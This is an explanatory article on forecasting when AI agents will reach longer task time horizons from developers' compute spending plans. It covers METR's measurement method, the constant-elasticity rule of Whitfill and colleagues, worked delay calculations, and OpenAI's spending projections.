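# Forecasting AI Capability from Compute Plans with a Constant Elasticity

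## The quantities involved: task length, compute and elasticity

A constant-elasticity forecast of AI capability uses a plan for future computing power to estimate when AI systems will reach given levels of skill. It starts from two trends. Since about 2019, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete has grown at a roughly steady rate, and so has the amount of computation developers use to build those agents. (An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task over many steps.) While both trends last, a forecaster can extend the capability trend. But it is unclear whether developers can keep multiplying their computing power at the recent pace through 2030. If they cannot, the forecaster needs a rule for how much slower compute growth reduces capability growth.

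In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) divide the past growth rate of capability by the past growth rate of compute, assume that this ratio will stay constant, and apply it to OpenAI's projection of its computing budget. In their main example, agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued.

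### How METR measures task length

The forecast measures capability by time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit, reports for each AI agent it tests. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the rest take from a minute to 30 hours. For instance, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Seven tasks are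 machine-learning research problems with a fixed rating of eight hours.

The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, on most of the tasks. They collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. The researchers had no human timings for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves.

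Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every run as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, describes the results fairly well. Written out, the probability p that an agent succeeds on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β are numbers that the researchers fit separately for each agent. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of β. So h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and it determines the distance between the 50% and 80% horizons. With β at 0.86, the curve reaches 80% at one fifth of h. OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes; on a curve of that steepness its 80% horizon would be 22 minutes. Kwa and colleagues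 found gaps of about this size, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

METR (2026) found that the logistic fit is very sensitive to how agents perform on very easy tasks, which tends to flatten the slope. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) describes an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. This differs from the time the agent spends working. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. "Serial" excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so an agent that solves a thousand one-hour maths problems has not shown a thousand-hour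 horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have a success rate far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also does not directly estimate the share of jobs that AI can do. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The human times also reflect how long the tasks take someone new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried issues from METR's own code base, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer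 to a new freelancer's first day than to an experienced employee's day of work.

### The seven-month trend

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (central estimate 207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). GPT-2, the earliest model, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, one of the latest, had a horizon about 3,300 times as long. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. The researchers extended the trend and projected that the horizon would reach one month, which they count as 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

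The compute-based forecast departs from this trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks, gives nearly the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, although growth since 2023 has been faster.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any single model. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. Much of that uncertainty is common to all models, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's measured horizon and barely changes the slope of the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. However, a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual spread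 between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 does not change the growth rate, so it matters less for a forecast built on growth rates. It still shifts the dates at which agents reach a given task length, by about eight months if the doubling time is seven months and by more if growth has slowed.

However, equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate each task's difficulty for AI from the pattern of successes and failures. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Outside that range, it rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore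 much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold rise. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their result matters for any forecast that treats all tenfold rises as equivalent.

### Kinds of compute

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer performs. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They often measure a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

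An AI developer uses compute for several purposes, which the forecast has to distinguish. Training compute, C, is used for the final training runs of models. Experimental compute, E, is used for trial runs and other research into better methods. Whitfill and colleagues relate the sum of the two, research compute, to the time horizon. They leave out inference compute, which is used to run trained models, whether to answer customers or to let a model reason for longer on a hard task.

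Final training runs can be a small part of a developer's total compute. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues set training compute at a tenth of the total, citing the research group Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A forecast from training compute alone would then leave out most of the compute a developer uses to improve its models.

Experiments yield better methods, which produce a more capable model from the same training compute. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the factor by which better methods multiply the value of each unit of training compute. Effective compute, AC, is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, C. If a developer uses four times as much training compute as before and its methods have become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold. The new model is as good as one trained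 by the old methods on twelve times the original compute.

### Growth rates, elasticity and power laws

Forecasters work with logarithms because growth in this field is fast enough to make ordinary percentages awkward. Here, a quantity's growth rate is the yearly change in its natural logarithm. Doubling a quantity adds 0.693 to its logarithm, so one that doubles every seven months grows at 0.693 divided by 7/12, or about 1.19 a year, and so multiplies by about 3.3 each year.

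Growth rates of this kind add when quantities are multiplied, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Saying that growth halves means that this rate halves. If it falls from 1.19 to 0.59, the doubling time lengthens from seven months to 14, and the yearly multiple drops from 3.3 to 1.8.

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one percent change in another. For large changes, it is the change in the logarithm of the first quantity divided by the change in the logarithm of the second. If compute rises fourfold and the time horizon doubles from 10 to 20 minutes, the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by 0.693 and that of compute by 1.386, so the elasticity is 0.5. The table continues this invented example in two ways.

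| Compute | Time horizon if the elasticity stays at 0.5 | Time horizon if the elasticity falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 16 | 40 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 64 | 80 minutes | 40 minutes |

In the middle column, every fourfold increase in compute doubles the horizon. In the right-hand column, the elasticity drops to 0.34 on the second step and 0.16 on the third. The two columns match on the first step, so a forecaster with only that data could pick the wrong one and be off by a factor of two at the bottom of the table.

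A relation whose elasticity never changes is a power law. Let X stand for compute and Y for the time horizon. If the elasticity is always c, then each small step in the logarithm of X brings c times that step in the logarithm of Y. Adding up the steps gives

ln Y = ln k + c ln X

for some fixed number k, and undoing the logarithms gives Y = kX^c. The middle column of the table is the case where k is ten minutes and c is 0.5. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope c, and a falling elasticity shows up as a line that bends towards the horizontal.

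Steady growth over time leads to the same formula. Suppose the logarithm of the horizon rises at a constant rate g and the logarithm of compute at a constant rate r. Each time the logarithm of compute rises by one, the logarithm of the horizon rises by g/r, so the horizon follows a power law in compute with c equal to g/r.

Whitfill and colleagues drew such a chart for OpenAI, covering 2018 to 2025. Research compute and the time horizon both follow approximately straight lines with nearly equal slopes, so the growth ratio c is close to one. Their forecast keeps that ratio fixed and multiplies it by OpenAI's planned compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve the growth of the horizon. The ratio includes the effect of better algorithms over those years as well as the effect of larger training runs. The same calculation would also produce a ratio for any two quantities that grew steadily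 over the same period, whether or not one caused the other's growth.

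## Converting compute growth into capability growth

The forecasting rule needs three growth rates: that of the time horizon in the past, that of compute over the same years, and that of compute in the developer's plan. Whitfill and colleagues combine them in one line:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The fraction in brackets is the growth ratio, c. The rule gives wrong results if a forecaster enters ordinary percentages instead of logarithmic growth rates.

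### The conversion rule

Suppose a developer's research compute grew 3.3-fold each year while the horizon doubled every seven months. Both have a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year, so the ratio is about 1. If the developer plans to expand its compute at half the old rate, the horizon's growth rate also halves, and its doubling time rises from seven months to 14.

Halving the wrong number is an easy mistake here. Halving the yearly multiple from 3.3 to 1.65 cuts the growth rate to 0.50 and gives a doubling time of almost 17 months. Halving the percentage increase from 230% to 115% cuts the growth rate only to 0.77, for a doubling time of 11 months.

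The rule can also be written as

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

In this form, the forecaster only needs to know the fraction by which compute growth changes. A plan that keeps compute growing at the old pace yields the old capability trend, whatever the value of c. If compute had grown tenfold a year in the past, c would be about 0.5, and halving compute growth would still lengthen the doubling time to 14 months. As Whitfill and colleagues point out, the forecast therefore does not depend on the near-equal slopes in OpenAI's data, which are a coincidence.

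However, the past and future figures have to cover the same kind of compute. An earlier forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, related task length to training compute alone, and its title implies a ratio of ln 5 / ln 10, or 0.7. If a forecaster multiplied that ratio by the growth of research compute in the example above, the predicted horizon would grow at 0.83 a year and double every ten months. The forecast would show a slowdown even though the developer had not slowed anything.

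Under a constant ratio, the horizon stops growing if compute stops growing, even though researchers could presumably keep finding better methods with the computers they have. Kwa and colleagues expected a milder effect, in which slower compute scaling could slow the trend but algorithmic improvements would make up part of the loss. With a constant ratio, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues get this result from a model in which experimental compute is the only input that limits research into algorithms.

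### How long a slowdown delays a milestone

With a constant ratio, the horizon is a power law in compute, so each task length requires a fixed amount of compute, and the compute plan determines the date when that amount is reached. With c equal to 1, the horizon is proportional to compute, so going from two hours to one month (167 hours) takes 83.5 times as much compute.

A short formula gives the delay from a single slowdown. Let D, the distance to the milestone, be the natural logarithm of the ratio of the target length to the current horizon. For a current horizon of two hours and a target of 167 hours, D is ln 83.5, or 4.42. If the horizon keeps growing at its old rate g, it reaches the target in D/g years.

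Now suppose that growth continues at g for T years and then falls to g'. The horizon covers a distance of gT before the slowdown, which leaves D − gT. At the slower rate, the rest takes (D − gT)/g' years, where it would have taken (D − gT)/g at the old rate. The first T years are the same in both cases, so the difference is

delay = (D − gT)(1/g' − 1/g)

The first bracket is the distance left when the slowdown starts, and the second is the extra time each unit of that distance takes. If gT is larger than D, the agent reaches the milestone before the slowdown and there is no delay.

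If the horizon's growth rate halves after 2.5 years, from 1.19 to 0.59 units a year, the horizon will have covered 2.97 units of the distance to a one-month task by then. Each remaining unit will take 0.84 years longer than it would have at the original rate.

Starting from a two-hour horizon, 4.42 − 2.97 = 1.45 units remain, so the agent reaches one-month tasks after 4.9 years instead of 3.7, a delay of about 1.2 years.

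With a starting horizon of 25 minutes, D is 5.99 and 3.02 units remain. The delay is about 2.5 years, and the agent reaches the target horizon after 7.6 years instead of five.

The same sums may be easier to follow in doublings. In 2.5 years the horizon doubles 4.3 times, from two hours to 39 hours for the first agent and from 25 minutes to about eight hours for the second. To reach 167 hours, the first agent then needs 2.1 more doublings and the second needs 4.4. Each of these takes 14 months instead of seven, so each adds seven months to the delay.

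The two starting points are close to the 50% and 80% horizons of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The table shows the formula's results for shorter and longer tasks, with the same slowdown.

| Task length | Delay from a two-hour horizon (about GPT-5's at 50%) | Delay from a 25-minute horizon (about GPT-5's at 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | almost none | 1.3 years |
| One month (167 hours) | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |
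| One year (2,000 hours) | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |

Delays increase down each column because the horizon must grow more to reach longer tasks, and all of that extra growth happens in the slow period. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has more growth left to make when growth slows. For tasks that the 50% horizon reaches only after the slowdown, this gap adds 1.2 to 1.5 years to the delay.

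Requiring still higher reliability would push the forecast dates back further. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, but measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Forecasts of when models will reach 99% reliability therefore have no measured horizon to start from.

A deeper slowdown lengthens the delays disproportionately. If growth falls to a quarter of its old rate instead of half, each remaining doubling takes 28 months, 21 months longer than before the slowdown. The extra time at half the old rate is 7 months, so the delays to one-month tasks triple, to 3.7 years from a two-hour horizon and 7.6 years from 25 minutes.

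### The 2025 forecast for OpenAI

Whitfill and colleagues published their forecast in November 2025. They estimated the ratio from OpenAI alone, which had the fullest record of both time horizons and compute. To estimate compute, they had to reconstruct OpenAI's research spending and then estimate how much computation it had bought.

They took the spending figures from OpenAI's Form 990 filings, the annual returns that American non-profits send to the tax authority (OpenAI began as a non-profit), and from Epoch AI data that already separated research from inference. For 2018 and 2022, they assumed that OpenAI spent nothing on inference.

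Whitfill and colleagues converted dollars into FLOP by reversing an existing method. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of a training run from its FLOP. The reverse calculation needs the price of computing time, the speed of the chips, and the share of that speed that the developer achieves in practice. In an invented example, $10 million buys five million chip-hours at $2 each. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, the money buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid and how fully it used them, but they expect the overall picture to be roughly right.

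For future compute, the researchers used OpenAI's projection of its computing costs up to 2030, which Efrati and Muppidi of The Information (2025) reported in *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate. Under these assumptions, research compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows. The projection ends in 2030, so they held later growth at the rate for 2029 to 2030.

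A slowdown around then is plausible for physical as well as financial reasons. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent a few chips almost immediately, but needs one to two years to build a data centre and four to five years to build a new chip factory.

On this path, agents can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and one-week tasks about two years later than on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative. They also ran a version with diminishing returns to training compute, in which the delays are longer.

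These delays are much longer than the ones from halved growth. Cutting growth to a quarter of the old rate delays one-month tasks by 3.7 and 7.6 years, which is closer to the published four and seven. But a single drop after 2.5 years does not reproduce the whole forecast, since it would barely delay one-week tasks at 50%. The published path has a separate growth rate between each pair of data points, so a forecaster has to add up the growth year by year until compute reaches the amount the milestone requires.

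The later dates depend heavily on the assumption about the years after 2030. OpenAI had published no projection for those years, and one assumed growth rate covers all of them. The date for one-month tasks at 50% reliability is 2033, three years after the projection ends. The date for 80% reliability is later than 2036, because the old trend reaches 80% some time after it reaches 50% in 2029, and the delay is seven years.

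Whitfill and colleagues released a web tool with the forecast for readers who want to try other assumptions. The user enters a path of future compute, in FLOP or 2025 dollars, and the tool returns the matching path of time horizons. For dollar inputs, the tool makes the same assumption about how much computation a dollar will buy.

### How errors carry into the dates

The current horizon, past horizon growth, and past and future compute growth are all uncertain, and errors in each affect the forecast dates differently.

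An error in the current horizon changes D. tdko, a commenter on LessWrong, gives 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5's horizon of 1 to 4.5 hours at 50% reliability and 8 to 65 minutes at 80% reliability. If growth halves after 2.5 years, the delay in reaching one-month tasks is 0.5 to 1.8 years across the 50% interval and 1.7 to 3.5 years across the 80% interval.

The old trend's date also depends on the starting level. In the month the forecast appeared, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's newest agent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at two hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. If the horizon doubles every seven months from the central estimate, it reaches 167 hours in spring 2029, which agrees with the published trend date. Starting from 350 minutes gives late 2028, and starting from 75 minutes gives around the start of 2030.

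An error in estimating a model's time horizon shifts the forecast date of a milestone further after a slowdown. METR puts the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction. That is one doubling, so it moves a milestone by seven months on the old trend and by 14 months once the growth rate has halved.

New measurements can substantially change a forecast's starting point. In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 would have reached only about four hours by then. If a forecast starts from 12 hours and still assumes the slowdown comes in early 2028, the delay to one-month tasks shrinks from 1.2 years to under three months. However, Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally, because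 the test suite has few very long tasks and some of the times humans need for them are guesses.

That difficulty affects any later attempt to restart the forecast from a current model. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used up to May 2026, and a one-month task is ten times longer than 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

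The past growth of the horizon is known more precisely, but any error in it carries through proportionally to the forecast. METR's original confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year, that interval gives a ratio between 0.88 and 1.28. After compute growth halves, the doubling time would then be between 11 and 16 months.

The choice of years can affect the estimate more than statistical error does. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth is a rate of 2.3 a year. If compute had kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth would be 1.9 instead of 1. At that ratio, the horizon would double about every seven months even if compute growth were cut in half. Kwa and colleagues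 had already found that the 2024 to 2025 trend alone would lead to a one-month horizon in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in this result because it was based on only seven models.

These intervals also don't account for possible biases in the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the human times for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, and the measured doubling time could be wrong.

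Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take 30. Leading agents crossed this range during the years from which Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio, so some of that growth may have come unusually easily. The ratio could therefore be too high for growth from two hours to one month, which lies wholly above this range.

Some errors in compute estimates cancel out when calculating growth. If the researchers assumed that OpenAI used its chips at 40% of their top speed when the true figure was 30% in every year, all their FLOP estimates are too high by the same factor and the growth rate is unaffected. If the true figure rose or fell over the period, the estimated growth rate is wrong. The estimated fraction by which compute growth slows is then wrong too, unless the error changes past and future growth rates by the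 same proportion.

The assumption about future growth in computation per dollar matters more when spending slows. Compute growth is the sum of growth in spending and growth in computation per dollar. Suppose these were 0.9 and 0.3 a year in the past, and spending growth falls to 0.3. Compute growth then halves, from 1.2 to 0.6. If computation per dollar also stopped improving, compute growth would fall to 0.3, a quarter of the old rate, and the delays would be three times as long as with compute growth of 0.6.

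Finally, the ratio may change in the future. Even a small change compounds as compute grows, because the forecast raises the growth in compute to the power c. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes under three values of the ratio.

| Growth in compute | Horizon growth if c = 0.9 | Horizon growth if c = 1 | Horizon growth if c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 8-fold | 10-fold | 13-fold |
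| 100-fold | 63-fold | 100-fold | 158-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 501-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,995-fold |

If the ratio turns out to be 0.9 instead of 1, the horizon will be about a fifth shorter than forecast after a tenfold increase in compute, and half as long as forecast after a thousandfold increase. The error in the forecast dates also grows for later milestones. If the horizon starts at two hours and compute growth halves after 2.5 years, a ratio 10% lower than expected delays reaching one-month tasks by about ten months and one-year tasks by more than 15 months.

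## From a spending plan to a path of research compute

Future compute growth is the one term in the conversion rule that comes from a developer's plan. Developers usually give their plans in dollars, often as a single total covering several years and every use of compute. The rule needs the yearly growth of research compute in FLOP. To get there, a forecaster has to estimate how much the developer will spend each year, how much computation a dollar will buy, and what share of it will go to research:

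research compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × research share

Research compute is the product of spending, computation per dollar, and the research share, so their continuous growth rates add. Suppose spending grows 1.5-fold a year (a rate of 0.41), a dollar buys 30% more computation each year (0.26), and the research share shrinks by a tenth each year (−0.11). Research compute then grows at a rate of 0.56, or about 1.76-fold a year.

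The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. If a forecaster starts from total spending, the share that goes to research also has to stay constant. The split of research compute between final training runs and experiments has to be stable too, even though it does not appear in the calculation, because the growth ratio gives a unit of compute the same weight in either use.

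### OpenAI's spending totals

The 2025 forecast used a projection from a report in The Information whose headline put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion. In the same month, Fortune (2025), also citing The Information, reported more than $150 billion for 2025 through 2030. The two figures may well cover different costs.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later spoke of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. A few months after that, in February 2026, the company told investors that its compute spending could approach $600 billion by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*. The second figure is less than half the first, possibly because commitments can run well past 2030. The investor Tunguz, for instance, counted $1.15 trillion of OpenAI commitments between 2025 and 2035. Anthropic's expected spending also extends past 2030. In a November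 2026 filing, the company reported more than $895 billion in expected spending, of which about $448 billion falls before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*.

By July 2026, OpenAI had raised its projection for 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal listed $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the $600 billion figure from February was for compute, while the $856 billion figure was for computing power and infrastructure, so part of the 43% increase may come from a change of definition.

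The newest figure is lower again. In November 2026, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler added up the computing contracts that OpenAI has disclosed and got $614 billion through 2030, assuming that every contract runs on schedule, as 杨 (2026) reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. His total leaves out anything OpenAI intends to buy but has not yet signed for, so it does not contradict the $750 billion or the $856 billion.

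### Why a total is not a growth rate

To turn a total into a growth rate, a forecaster needs at least a starting point. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If spending then grows by the same factor r every year, the five years from 2026 to 2030 cost, in billions of dollars,

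50 × (1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴)

A total of $600 billion requires the bracket to equal 12, so r is about 1.45. A total of $856 billion requires 17.1, so r is about 1.65. The table adds a 30% yearly gain in computation per dollar and uses a growth ratio of 1, with the research share held constant.

| Total for 2026–2030 | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon |
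|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45-fold | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| $750 billion | 1.57-fold | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| $856 billion | 1.65-fold | 2.1-fold | 11 months |

An extra $256 billion shortens the doubling time by only about two months. In all three plans, compute spending grows much more slowly than it has in the recent past. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. Between 2026 and 2030, the horizon would grow about 13-fold on the smallest plan and 21-fold on the largest, compared with 116-fold if it kept doubling every seven months.

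A higher total does not necessarily mean faster growth. If OpenAI had also raised its 2026 spending by 43%, to about $72 billion, the $856 billion plan would have the same growth rate as the $600 billion plan.

The timing within the five years matters at least as much. The next table shows three invented ways to spend $600 billion, in rounded billions of dollars a year. The last column extends the growth from 2029 to 2030, as the 2025 forecast did.

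| Path | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Doubling time after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 50 | 72 | 105 | 152 | 220 | 13 months |
| Early rise | 50 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 32 months |
| Late rise | 50 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 250 | 11 months |

On the early path, spending stops growing by 2029, and from then on compute grows only because computing gets cheaper. A forecaster who extends that path predicts very slow progress in the 2030s, even though the developer spends as much by 2030 as it does on the other two paths.

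OpenAI's plans seem closer to the early path. In a forecast from the first quarter of 2026, the company expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training. It planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. If the $440 billion covers 2026 through 2030, about $343 billion remains for the last three years, so training spending would grow about 1.3-fold a year after 2027. With computation per dollar improving by 30% a year, research compute would grow 2.6-fold in 2027 and about 1.7-fold a year after that. At a ratio of 1, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from under nine months in 2027 to almost 16 months in later years.

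That series is probably the best public input for the formula, because it leaves out the cost of serving customers. It is unclear whether "training" includes all experiments, but it must include many of them. OpenAI's final training runs cost only about $500 million in 2024, so spending $32 billion on final runs alone would be a 64-fold increase in two years.

Moerdler's numbers have a similar shape. In Moerdler's estimate, yearly spending peaks at $184 billion in 2031, whereas steady growth from $50 billion a year to a cumulative total of $614 billion would take it to about $228 billion in 2030. Spending therefore has to rise quickly at first and then level off. Some of the levelling off is probably an artefact, since few companies have signed contracts for the early 2030s yet. In Tunguz's path, which Tunguz calls a guess, growth instead speeds up, from 54% in 2029 to 70% in 2030, when spending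 reaches $295 billion. Extending the two paths beyond 2030 would give very different dates for long tasks.

### What a dollar buys

The 30% figure is Epoch AI's estimate of how much more cost-effective AI chips have become each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same number. Using data on 500 AI supercomputers, it found that performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost doubled every year. Those are continuous annual growth rates of 0.92 and 0.69, and the difference, 0.23, means that a dollar of hardware bought about 26% more computing power each year.

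Both estimates are about buying chips, and Pilz and colleagues measured what the machines could do at full speed. OpenAI rents most of its chips, and no developer keeps them at full speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for both by converting in the same way as the 2025 forecast. As a formula for computation per dollar, this is

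FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) / price per chip-hour

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the developer achieves. For the Nvidia H800, a chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second at peak, they assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% in ordinary training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The least favourable combination gives 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and the most favourable 8.3 × 10^17, almost five times as much.

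A constant error of that size would not affect the growth rate, but several of these inputs are changing. Rental prices for chips rose about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI, as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for supply. For a company that pays the going rate, this increase offsets a year's improvement in the chips.

Utilisation may also be falling. Denain and Wu assume a lower rate for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, because much of that time goes to generating text. Suppose a developer used to spend its whole training budget at 25% utilisation and now spends half of it on reinforcement learning at 10%. Average utilisation drops to 17.5%, which offsets about 16 months of hardware progress.

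Changes in how chips store numbers have the opposite effect. Denain and Wu put the chip's peak speed about 50% higher when a developer trains with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A developer that switches gets more FLOP per dollar, but each operation is less precise, so the extra operations may not all be as useful as the old ones. Li reports an even wider gap between units in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster therefore has to count past and future compute in the same unit.

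If the amount of computation a dollar buys stopped growing after 2026, the horizon would double every 22 months on the $600 billion plan instead of every 13. That difference is several times larger than the difference in doubling time between the $600 billion and $856 billion plans.

### How much goes to research

In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference, by Epoch AI's estimate, so research took 74% of the two combined. In 2025 the split was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The fall from 74% to 50% lowers research compute's logarithmic growth rate for 2025 by 0.39. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled that year, so at these shares its research compute would have grown only about 2.7-fold.

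OpenAI's documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute in 2024, but the company was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI's estimate assumed two years and so doubled the $1 billion. Assuming three years would raise total research compute, including training, to $6 billion and its share to 77%, which is not a big change. The estimate leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

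At other companies, the research share of compute spending varies widely. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a research share of 60%, according to figures Epoch AI compiled. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which have far less revenue, had shares of 79% and 95% in parts of the same year. A developer with few customers has little inference to pay for. As it gains customers, its research share is likely to fall, and research compute then grows more slowly than total compute until the share stabilizes.

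The share of its compute that OpenAI will devote to research is hard to predict. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to process them. That could push developers to use more of their chips to serve customers. If research's share fell from a half in 2026 to a quarter in 2030, the annual log growth rate of research compute would be 0.17 lower, and on the $600 billion plan the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 13 months to 18.

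In OpenAI's own forecast from early 2026, the share rises, and training makes up about two thirds of the $665 billion. Going from a half to two thirds is a one-time gain, equal to about five months of compute growth on the $600 billion plan.

Better data on these shares may be coming. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and it gave a snapshot of its own allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

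### Training runs and experiments

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

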